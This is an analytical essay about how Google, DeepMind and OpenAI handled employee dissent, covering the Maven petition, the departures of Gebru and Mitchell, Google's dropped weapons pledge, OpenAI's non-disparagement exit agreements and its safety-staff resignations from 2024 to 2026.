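Google did not punish people for signing the Maven petition, but its treatment of organisers is harder to assess. In November 2018 about 20,000 employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment, including large payments to executives accused of it. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organise both the walkout and the petition, said in April 2019 that Google had told her to abandon her outside work on AI ethics if she wanted to stay. Claire Stapleton, another organiser of the walkout, said her managers had told her she would be demoted. Google denied retaliating against either of them, and both left that summer.

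In November 2019 Google fired four employees who had been active in protests, including protests against its work for the US border agency. Google said they had broken its data-security rules by searching for and sharing colleagues' documents. The employees said Google was punishing them for organising. A year later the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law, issued a complaint accusing Google of unlawfully monitoring and firing workers who had organised.

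Organising also became harder for everyone else. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, recalled in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) that Google closed its internal social network and many of its internal mailing lists after the petition. Google may have had other reasons to close them, such as leaks or bitter arguments between colleagues, but the effect on future petitioners would be the same.

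The largest dismissals came in April 2024, after employees held sit-ins at two offices over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to Israel. Google dismissed about 50 people. It said all of them had taken part in disrupting work, but the organisers said some had only been standing nearby. A company can reasonably forbid its staff to occupy an executive's office and still be willing to hear their views on a contract, but Google also kept the contract.

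### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Before she joined Google, Gebru was known for research showing that commercial face-analysis software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. At Google she led the Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 the two of them, the linguist Emily Bender and several others wrote the paper later published as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that ever-larger language models use a lot of energy, pick up prejudices from training text too large for anyone to inspect, and draw research away from other approaches. They also warned that people mistake the models' fluent output for understanding. Google was already using such models in its search engine.

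Google's researchers needed internal approval before submitting a paper to a conference. Gebru and her co-authors asked for it in early October, a day or so before the deadline, and received it. In November, managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, explained why in an email to staff that he later made public. He wrote that reviewers needed two weeks and that the paper had ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased.

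Colleagues replied that papers often went through shortly before a deadline. Nicolas Le Roux, who had worked at Google, said that its reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive information and never for how well they covered earlier research. Even if Dean was right about the omissions, the paper already cited more than a hundred works, and its authors could easily have added a few more. Asking them to do so would have been the usual remedy. Google seems to have held a paper that criticised its technology to a stricter standard than other papers.

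Gebru offered to take her name off the paper on certain conditions, mainly that Google tell her who had called for the withdrawal and exactly what they had said, and that it discuss with her team how it would handle such papers in future. If Google refused, she would agree a date to leave. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women and their allies, complaining about how Google treated people from under-represented groups and advising colleagues to stop writing diversity documents because they made no difference. On 2 December, while she was on holiday, a manager replied that Google could not meet her conditions and accepted her resignation. The manager added that her employment would end at once because parts of her message to the mailing list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

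Google based its claim that Gebru resigned on emails in which she said she would leave if it refused her conditions. But she had proposed to settle the date later, and Google chose it without her. It ended her employment overnight and gave her conduct as the reason for the hurry, which is much closer to firing her than to accepting a resignation. That conduct was also internal dissent. Google could fairly object to a manager telling colleagues to stop contributing to a company programme, but it could have reprimanded her for that.

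Nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,000 outsiders signed a letter protesting Gebru's departure. Pichai apologised that the departure had led some employees to question their place at Google, and promised a review, but did not say that the company had been wrong to let her go. Google locked Mitchell out of her account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February, saying that she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. According to press reports, she had been using a program to search her messages for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru. We would need to know how Google treated employees who copied similar files but had no dispute with it to judge whether its stated reason was a pretext.

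On the day it dismissed Mitchell, Google also told staff what it would change because of the review. It would consider progress on diversity when assessing senior executives, streamline the approval of research papers, introduce new procedures for sensitive departures, and assign more staff to employee retention. It did not publish the review's findings. The change to paper approvals addressed part of Gebru's complaint, but came too late to help her or Mitchell. Samy Bengio, the research manager who had supervised them, resigned that spring.

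### The end of the weapons pledge

In February 2025, less than seven years after Google adopted its 2018 principles, it removed their prohibitions on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, co-wrote the announcement. He later told an interviewer that the world had become more dangerous and that companies needed to work with governments. He said nothing had changed about the principles, because the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, objected that principles are meant to bind people beforehand, so that they cannot reason their way around them once the benefits look large enough. That seems right about the 2018 prohibitions, which were useful to employees because Google could not reopen them for each contract.

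Turner's essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) describes Turner's attempt to restore some limits. Early in 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. In late February Turner collected about 250 signatures in a day or two for a petition asking Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, to stop any deal that allowed mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Turner also spent holiday time writing a 25-page proposal with contract wording and a review body, and sent it to Hassabis. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred Turner to their subordinates, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. Turner offered to fly to London to answer questions and got no reply.

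In late April more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work, disclose Google's existing Pentagon contracts and set up an ethics board with employees on it. They included over 18 senior staff, some of them vice-presidents, according to Quartz (2026). Google signed a contract for classified work within days. The contract says that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over lawful uses and requires it to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. A DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that Google never clearly informed staff that it was negotiating the deal or had signed it. A company memo said that Google "proudly" worked with the US military.

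Turner's account is one-sided, and Turner admits that readers cannot verify what it says about private conversations. It does include one fact in Google's favour. In February the company had pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, though its official reason was a lack of resources. So Google still had a procedure that could stop a weapons project. Under the classified contract, such a procedure would have much less information to assess, since Google may never learn what the Pentagon does with the model.

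Turner left over the deal, as did René Mayrhofer, a director for Android security, who said management had lost its moral compass. Sofia Liguori's departure had the most effect on Google. She was a DeepMind engineer in London who worked on saving energy in electricity grids. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes her attempts to object from inside. A senior manager refused her request to discuss Project Nimbus at a team meeting. When she posted news articles about it on internal channels, those containing the word "genocide" were removed under a rule against aggressive language. She resigned in October 2026.

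Her contract contained a lifelong non-disparagement clause, and she ignored it. Other British employees checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. In early November, after dozens of them had discussed the clauses internally, an executive told staff that Google did not enforce them against people who had left. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that Google also confirmed its newest contracts no longer banned disparagement after employment ended. Employees with old contracts still want the wording removed, which is sensible, because a later executive could change the policy. By December the company was looking at amending those contracts too, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026).

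### Why did Google respond so differently?

One explanation is the number of critics. About one employee in twenty signed the Maven petition. The letter of April 2026 eventually gathered around a thousand names, nearer one in two hundred, because the workforce had more than doubled. Gebru had several co-authors when managers ordered her to withdraw the paper. Thousands signed in support of her, but only after she had gone, when giving in would have meant taking her back. If this explanation is right, Google responds to pressure and not to reasons, and an employee who is the first to notice a danger would have little hope of being heard, however good her evidence.

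Another explanation is how easily Google could do without the people who objected. Turner guessed that it would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, but might care about ten who were hard to replace, or about Dean alone. Layoffs across the industry have also made threats to resign less frightening to employers. The work has changed too. Maven needed engineers to build something for the military, and in 2018 nine engineers reportedly refused to build a security feature that Google needed to win sensitive government contracts. In 2026 the Pentagon was buying access to Gemini, the general-purpose model that DeepMind's staff were improving anyway, so an engineer could no longer refuse to help the military project without refusing to work on Gemini at all. If this explanation is right, Google tolerated dissent as a form of bargaining, and would tolerate it only from staff whose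 refusal could delay something. That would not include Gebru, who was eminent but not needed for building language models.

The commercial stakes fit the main episodes better. Maven was a small contract in a business that Google was only beginning to enter, while Gebru's paper criticised a technology that Google's search engine already relied on. By 2026 a refusal could have cost Google more than the contract, as it had just seen from what the Pentagon did to Anthropic. The withdrawals from the $10 billion cloud contract and the drone contest fit less well. They suggest that Google has some disposition to act on ethical objections, but that it gives way when acting on them becomes expensive enough. Many people are like that, and it is better than having no such disposition. But the most valuable AI systems are likely to be among the most dangerous, so this disposition would tend to fail in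 the cases where employees' warnings matter most.

The 2018 concession may also have harmed Google more than anyone expected at the time. According to a news report that Turner quotes, some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google in March 2026 because it had dropped Maven, and they worried that it might back out again. They were treating the response to one petition as evidence of a lasting trait, but Google has not backed out again so far.

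A change of leadership explains less, because Pichai was chief executive throughout. Greene did leave Google early in 2019, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, gave up their executive posts at the end of that year. If tolerance left with them, it had belonged to particular managers and not to the company, which would fit the summative account. But Dean, who defended the decision to withdraw Gebru's paper, signed a court brief in 2026 supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, while Google stayed out of the case. It is more plausible that the same people acted differently under different pressures, as a situationist would predict.

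Only part of the openness to dissent suggested by Google's response to the Maven petition has lasted. Employees who sign petitions at Google have generally kept their jobs, in 2018 and since, but organisers have been less secure. A petition is also now much less likely to change a decision, or even to get a reply that addresses its arguments.

Some DeepMind staff have concluded that they need a way to hold managers accountable. In May 2026, union members there voted 98 per cent in favour of seeking recognition, Fortune (2026) reported. On 12 November two unions asked a government committee to confirm that they had enough support for a formal ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). A union official said that management had treated earlier talks as box-ticking, while DeepMind said that it had listened to employees on both sides and acted in good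 faith. The organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. According to Steinhorn, the company maintains that a union could bargain over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts its members work on.

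## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 non-disparagement dispute

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company or tell anyone about the ban. The DeepMind contract that Sofia Liguori ignored also banned criticism for life, but it didn't threaten earned shares or require secrecy about the ban. OpenAI dropped its terms within a week of the first news report about them.

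### What leavers had to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled the holder to a share of the company's profits. Employees could sell these units only in tender offers, which were sales that OpenAI organised from time to time. A sale in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

New employees agreed to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose even their vested units. This probably did not alarm them, because a general release is normally a promise not to sue over past events. They saw the release only when they resigned. OpenAI (2024) sent one copy with a letter that repeated the 60-day limit, but the release became void unless the employee signed it within seven days.

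By signing, the employee agreed

1. to give up almost every legal claim against the company, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing;
2. not to make "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements to anyone in a way calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation, with no exception for true statements and no end date;
3. to keep the terms secret forever from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family; and
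4. to pay for any damage caused by breaking these promises, and to hand back the units.

In return, the employee kept the units they had already earned. OpenAI paid nothing extra and made no promise about what it would say about the employee.

The release allowed people to give information to government agencies and preserved their legal right to organise. Former employees could report a crime to a regulator, but they gave up any money they might win as a result. Whistleblowers later raised this term in a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A researcher who thought that OpenAI was taking lawful but reckless risks had no obvious agency to go to, and had promised not to tell the public.

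The secrecy of the exit agreement mattered as much as its ban on criticism, because current employees mostly did not know what they would have to sign and so could not object to it. Outsiders who did not know about the agreement would naturally assume that former employees who said nothing had no serious complaints. Hirschman thought that an organisation learns little when people leave without saying why, and OpenAI's exit agreement kept everyone else from learning their reasons too.

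### What refusal could cost

OpenAI could threaten to cancel the units of people who refused to sign, or to exclude those people from tender offers while leaving the units in their names. Vox reported that the company switched to the second threat after one former employee turned down the first release and consulted a lawyer. The later documents warned him that he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events".

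Suppose a hypothetical researcher leaves OpenAI with vested units worth $1.5 million and other savings of $250,000. If she refuses to sign the exit agreement and OpenAI cancels her units, she loses about 86 per cent of her wealth. Even if she thinks the chance of cancellation is only 10 per cent, her expected loss from refusing is $150,000.

If OpenAI excludes her from tender offers instead, she still has $1.5 million on paper but can't use it to buy a house. If she sees a 60 per cent chance of eventually selling at the same price, for instance because the company goes public, exclusion costs her $600,000 on average, and she has to wait years for the chance to sell. OpenAI can still truthfully say that it has never taken anyone's units.

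Signing would not make her entirely safe either. If she later criticised the company, it could try to recover the units and sue her for the harm to its business, possibly for more than she owns. It isn't surprising that most people signed, since an employee who refused would gain only the freedom to say things she might never want to say, and saying them would mostly benefit other people.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the release. He had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly around the time it developed artificial general intelligence. He estimated that the units he was giving up made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth, and he wrote afterwards that he did not know whether it had been worth it. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still bound him, so he could criticise OpenAI but not reveal its secrets. He had not promised to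 keep quiet about the release, however, so he could tell people that he had refused it.

### From the first report to the memo

Kelsey Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024) appeared in Vox on 17 May, the same week that the two leaders of OpenAI's main safety team resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, had at first given no explanation beyond "I resigned." Piper had seen the exit agreement, and she described its lifelong ban on disparagement, the secrecy, the threat to vested equity and Kokotajlo's refusal to sign. OpenAI responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked a spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied that the statement "reflects reality."

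The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised in a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. Altman repeated that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity, said that the provision should never have been in any of its documents, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had noticed it about a month earlier, and he took the blame for how long it had lasted.

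On 22 May Piper published a second report, with leaked documents. Kwon had signed the letter telling departing employees they must sign a release to keep their units. The release carried the name of Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. On 10 April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation documents of the company that held employees' equity. Under those documents, former employees would lose their vested units if they did not sign a release within 60 days. OpenAI could also reduce to zero the units of anyone it dismissed, and it had absolute discretion over who took part in tender offers. When Vox asked how these clauses could have got into the documents without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not directly answer.

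Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting that day. On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that, whether or not they had signed an agreement, it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company also removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". A provision is mutual if the company has also promised not to disparage the employee.

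### Does a threat matter if nobody carries it out?

OpenAI's main defence was that it had never taken away anyone's vested equity. If that is true, Kokotajlo did not lose his units, and the company's conduct was much better than its contracts, since taking a critic's equity would have been worse than threatening to.

However, a company seldom has to carry out an effective threat, because people who sign and keep quiet give it no reason to penalise them. One would therefore expect few or no cancellations whether employees had ignored the threat or nearly all had obeyed it. Those deciding whether to sign could not know that OpenAI would never act on it. When one asked for two more weeks to review the agreement, a company representative replied that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". If OpenAI never intended to cancel anyone's units, its representatives were misleading people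 about most of their savings as they decided whether to sign.

It is hard to know how much criticism this prevented. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post written soon after the memo, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed. One signatory, who had since moved to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, replied that fear of a financial penalty had never affected their decisions. They had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. But they thought signing had probably influenced them anyway, because they wanted AI companies to see them as someone who keeps agreements. This kind of influence does not depend on whether a court would enforce the clause, and is probably strongest on conscientious people.

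The post also listed former OpenAI employees who had gone on to test AI models or advise governments, and argued that the public could not trust them to judge the company if they had secretly promised not to criticise it. Jacob Hilton, who had signed one of the agreements, disagreed. He said that officials in such jobs seldom disparage particular companies, usually for good reason, since they want to appear impartial. Another commenter replied that someone might fear that even a test report ranking OpenAI below its competitors would count as disparagement, and that readers need to know about such a promise to judge the report. The reply seems stronger, because the secrecy deprived readers of that information even if no official ever changed a word. The secrecy was also unfair to people on the list who had promised nothing, several of whom had to ask for their names to be removed.

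### Standard practice, negligence or vice?

When a departing employee asked for more time, OpenAI's representative said that the company was "just doing things by the book". The claim had some basis, since employers often ask leavers to settle any legal claims, and some pay severance in return for a promise not to disparage them. Anthropic has also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. But severance is extra money, and an employee who turns it down loses nothing they already have. OpenAI asked people to sign in order to keep vested equity, which they had already earned, just as they had earned last year's salary. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

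The deadline is also hard to defend as routine. OpenAI's letter gave people 60 days to sign a release, so it is unclear why the release had to lapse after seven. The short deadline most likely got people to sign before they could find a lawyer. The former employee at METR later received legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable, which suggests that advice would have been useful before signing. Standard practice explains why OpenAI wanted a release of legal claims, but not the seven-day deadline or the agreement's other terms.

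Negligence explains more. The leaked documents do not show who drafted the terms. A lawyer may have compiled them in 2019 from other companies' contracts, and busy executives may then have signed them without reading them. Altman's signature proves only that he could have learned about the provisions. In that case, OpenAI might resemble the fictional company ACME, which polluted a river although none of its employees was careless.

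But negligence explains the documents better than it explains how people at OpenAI used them. When a former employee brought in a lawyer, somebody replaced one threat with another, and somebody refused requests for another week or two. Vox could not establish who had authorised the warning about tender offers, but whoever wrote it must have been thinking about how to get a signature. Kwon's remark that the team had noticed the problem a month earlier does little to support negligence as an explanation either. OpenAI also said that it had noticed in February, and it was still issuing the old terms on 29 April. In that time it could easily have emailed leavers to say that their units were safe, but it did so only after Piper's report.

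The record fits Baddorf and McKay's account of a collective vice fairly well. The practice was stable, lasting about five years, and reasonably broad, since it was part of the standard exit papers. It also concerned criticism directly, since the release explicitly barred disparaging statements. On their theory, it would not matter whether any executive felt hostile to critics.

Fricker's theory is harder to apply here because it requires a shared commitment. Most of OpenAI's staff did not know about the ban on disparagement and were furious when they found out, so they could not have shared a commitment to it or even gone along with one. If there was a vice, it belonged to the leadership and the departments that handled departures, not to the staff as a whole. That does not excuse the company, since those are the people who decide how it treats its critics.

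The most plausible reading is therefore that OpenAI had a vice of suppressing criticism by former employees, and that its senior executives were at least negligent in letting it continue. The documents do not settle whether Altman lied. His apology was dishonest if he knew about the threats; otherwise, OpenAI was threatening former employees' savings under documents he had signed, and nobody had made sure he understood them.

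The correction is also weak evidence of OpenAI's openness. Before May 2024, the people who objected were departing employees negotiating individually and in private, and at least one of them received a new threat in reply. The company changed course six days after the story became public. We can't know whether it would have ignored a protest by current staff, because they couldn't object until someone had refused to sign or had broken the promise of secrecy.

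OpenAI responded quickly once the story was out. Altman first invited worried former employees to contact him, and the memo then went further by releasing most of them from their non-disparagement obligations without their having to ask. But the change cost OpenAI no revenue and delayed no product, so it is weak evidence that the company had come to value criticism.

### What restrictions remained

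Only five people had publicly confirmed their release when *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* appeared, so some observers suspected that OpenAI had released only a few people for the headlines. Piper thought this unlikely. About half a dozen former employees she already knew had told her they were free, and she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, apart from those with mutual agreements. People with mutual agreements included Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and probably the former employees who now lead Anthropic. Not everyone who had signed before 2019 heard from the company, but those who wrote to its personnel department could get a release.

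The secrecy clause also made the releases look rarer than they were. A person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 wrote in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that OpenAI's email had freed them to criticise the company, but apparently not to reveal that they had ever agreed not to criticise it. They asked OpenAI for permission to mention the agreement, and OpenAI gave it. Others may not have thought to ask, or may not have wanted to join a public dispute with their former employer.

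The announcement left some legal uncertainty. The former employee at METR pointed out that the agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides, while OpenAI had only sent an email. An arbitrator would probably be reluctant to let the company break a written promise to hundreds of people, but a former employee would have had to risk their savings to test this. As of May 2024, OpenAI had also not promised to let its critics take part in tender offers. Its spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", but this statement did not cover what they said about the company.

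In April 2025, twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo and Hilton, asked a federal court to hear them in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, had brought over OpenAI's plan to restructure. They argued that the company was abandoning its non-profit roots. According to The Decoder, they also alleged that OpenAI had used its non-profit structure to recruit people worried about safety, some of whom had turned down offers from Google and Anthropic. They probably would not have made such a filing while the old agreements were in force.

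One of the twelve, Todor Markov, attached a declaration about the exit agreements. He recalled Altman telling a company-wide meeting that he had not known about the clause, shortly before Vox published the documents with Altman's signature. Markov concluded that Altman "was a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" and was therefore probably also insincere about OpenAI's charter, its public promise to put safety and the benefit of humanity first. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI did not comment directly on these allegations, but said that its non-profit "isn't going anywhere" and its mission would stay the same.

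Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but a large part of his savings was still in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money if Musk won. That makes him a more credible witness to what he heard at the meeting. His conclusion about the charter is more speculative, because someone may lie about an embarrassing contract and still believe in the company's mission. The judge declined to accept the brief because its factual claims did not help with the legal questions she then had to decide.

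Former employees still had other reasons to stay silent after the ban on criticism ended. The former employee at METR thought that confidentiality agreements did more than the ban to prevent criticism, because the most useful criticism usually draws on what somebody saw inside the company. They also said that a company can punish critics informally by losing interest in working with them, enforcing its confidentiality rules more strictly against them, or making life harder for their friends who still work there.

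## Resignations of safety staff at OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

After OpenAI dropped its ban on criticism in May 2024, most people who resigned were free to say why. Over the next two years, many of its safety staff left, and the company disbanded or reorganized most of the teams they had worked in. OpenAI may drive out people who worry about safety, as critics often conclude, but the number of departures doesn't establish this, because people leave jobs for many reasons and several of the best-known leavers did not complain about OpenAI.

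### Sutskever, Leike and the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. That November the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, with Sutskever voting in favour. The staff rebelled, Altman came back within days, and Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in it. Sutskever formally stayed at the company but never returned to work.

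Both men announced their resignations on 14 May 2024. Sutskever said he was confident that the company would make artificial general intelligence (AGI) "both safe and beneficial". His statement is hard to weigh because OpenAI's exit papers still forbade criticism that week. He soon founded his own AI company focused on safety.

Leike explained his resignation three days later. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes him as saying that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time", and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, and he urged his remaining colleagues to change the company's culture. This was a clear resignation in protest, after he had long tried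 to voice his objections inside the company. His remark about products has some independent support. OpenAI had launched its GPT-4o model that same week, and *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) cites sources who said staff had only nine days to test the model's safety.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep improving. They also made clear that they would put more effort into testing models under development and less into theories about how to control future ones. This responded to Leike's reasons, but mostly by confirming that they disagreed with him. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team and told its remaining members, about 25 people, that they would move to other teams. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it was merging them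 into its broader research arm instead of keeping them separate.

### The promise of 20 per cent

Leike's complaint about computing power concerned a public promise. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), by Leike and Sutskever, committed the company to spending "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" on the problem of controlling superintelligent systems. "Compute" here means time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models, which researchers need to try out their ideas on large models.

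*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team, who all said that it never received close to 20 per cent. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity in between, but it routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, a vice-president of research, passed on the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, helped to decide them. Five of the sources said that the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever stopped working. He had been the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for the team's share. The sixth source thought the shortage had existed from the beginning. All six spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, vested equity or both.

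Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what the promise meant. One source said that nobody ever told the team whether to expect 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of it at the end. The 20 per cent was also a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not of what it would buy later. If OpenAI hypothetically had 100,000 chips then and doubled its supply every year, a promise of 5 per cent a year would give the team 5,000 chips. That would be 5 per cent of the company's supply in the first year but only about 0.6 per cent in the fourth. Most people who heard the 20 per cent figure probably imagined a more generous promise.

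On that reading, the team was due only about 4 per cent in the ten months it existed, so receiving far less than 20 per cent does not prove a breach. But OpenAI also refused the team's requests and then dissolved it with more than three years to go. These decisions are hard to reconcile with the promise unless other teams took over both the work and the chips. OpenAI later implied something like this. In August 2024, after questions from five US senators, the company said it would uphold the commitment, and Altman described it as covering "safety efforts across the entire company" (NDTV, 2024).

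The 2023 announcement said that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, but it reserved the compute for superintelligence and described the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If OpenAI now counts that existing work too, its promise has become much easier to keep. The four years end in July 2027, and it is unclear how much compute has gone to safety research since the team closed, so OpenAI may still keep the promise as literally worded. But it did not give the team what Leike and Sutskever had good reason to expect.

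Chips were scarce, and a company can listen carefully to a request for them and still be right to refuse it. But when executives repeatedly deny a team resources that the company has publicly promised, the team will reasonably conclude that asking is pointless.

### Kokotajlo's count and Brundage's farewell

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement when he left in April 2024. That August he told Goldman that only about 16 of the about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety were still at the company (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024). Those who had left included John Schulman, another co-founder, who went to Anthropic. Kokotajlo did not think they had coordinated, and described "people sort of individually giving up" as the company turned towards products.

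He suspected that many of them shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and not ready for it, but he admitted that he could not speak for them all. He also said that researchers who wanted to publish work on the risks of AGI faced a chilling effect, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate" about risks was crucial.

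The count is a critic's estimate, made four months after he left. It excludes people who worked on the safety of existing products, and some of those who remained had found other teams where they could do similar research. Lists of departures can also mix resignations with firings. Fortune (2024) named Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had resigned, alongside Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking information.

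Miles Brundage resigned in October 2024 on much friendlier terms. He had worked at OpenAI for over six years, most recently advising its executives and board on AGI readiness, or how well prepared the company and the world were for more powerful AI. *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* gives three reasons for his departure. He wanted to publish more freely, he wanted to be independent of the industry whose regulation he studied, and he had already told OpenAI's leaders most of what he thought they needed to do. He thought some limits on publication were reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's rules, but the company's restrictions had become too much for him.

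Journalists widely quoted Miles Brundage's remark that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. They less often quoted his next comment, that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He encouraged most people who could work at OpenAI to do so. The company offered him funding and early access to its models for his new research, and would have no right to review what he wrote. He had not decided whether to accept, because he wanted to be independent and to be seen as independent.

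Brundage may also have left because he was losing responsibilities, though he did not mention this as a reason. Meyer points out that OpenAI had been hiring senior policy staff who took over parts of Brundage's work, and that his economics researchers had just moved to a new chief economist. Early employees of fast-growing companies often lose responsibilities this way, and some leave.

OpenAI distributed the rest of his AGI Readiness team among other teams. One member, Rosie Campbell, testified about this in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to Piedmont Exedra, OpenAI gave her the chance to find another job there, but she left because she saw none in which she could do the work she cared about. Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, and the jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026).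 But she is unlikely to have invented the offer of another job to help Musk. She resigned voluntarily only in the sense that she could have stayed and done different work.

### The departures of 2026

Zoë Hitzig resigned on 9 February 2026 because OpenAI had begun showing advertisements in ChatGPT. She had been a researcher there for two years, helping to guide safety policies and shape how the company built and priced its models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) summarises the essay she published in The New York Times. Hitzig worried that advertisers could manipulate people using what they had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and religious beliefs. She said people had shared this information because they thought ChatGPT had no ulterior motive. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself, but she expected only the first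 advertisements to follow OpenAI's stated principles, because the company was creating "strong incentives to override its own rules". She suggested alternatives, such as using profits from some customers to pay for others, or putting users' data under independent control. Altman argued that advertisements let OpenAI offer better models to people who cannot afford a subscription.

In the same week, KFGO noted reports that OpenAI had fired a safety executive who had opposed a plan for erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denied.

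Caitlin Kalinowski left in March over OpenAI's contract to supply its models to the Pentagon. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight, and lethal autonomy without human authorisation, "deserved more deliberation than they got" (quoted in Oreskovic, *A high profile OpenAI departure points straight at the Pentagon deal*, 2026). Her main complaint was that OpenAI had announced the deal before defining its safeguards. She also said that her decision was about "principle, not people", and praised Altman. OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI also accepted looser wording about "all lawful use". Kalinowski was not a member of the safety staff, although lists of their departures often include her. She managed hardware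 and operations for the robotics division, and OpenAI pointed out that she was not a researcher.

Joshua Achiam's exit in July was harder to call a protest. He had worked at OpenAI for nearly nine years, partly on safety, and his last title was chief futurist. AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), a summary of a Wired report, says he told staff that no single incident had caused his decision and that he planned to keep working on safe AI outside the large companies. Two months earlier, according to Miller's *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* (2026), he was one of several witnesses who disputed Musk's claim that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to safety. If his testimony was sincere, he did not leave because he agreed with Musk.

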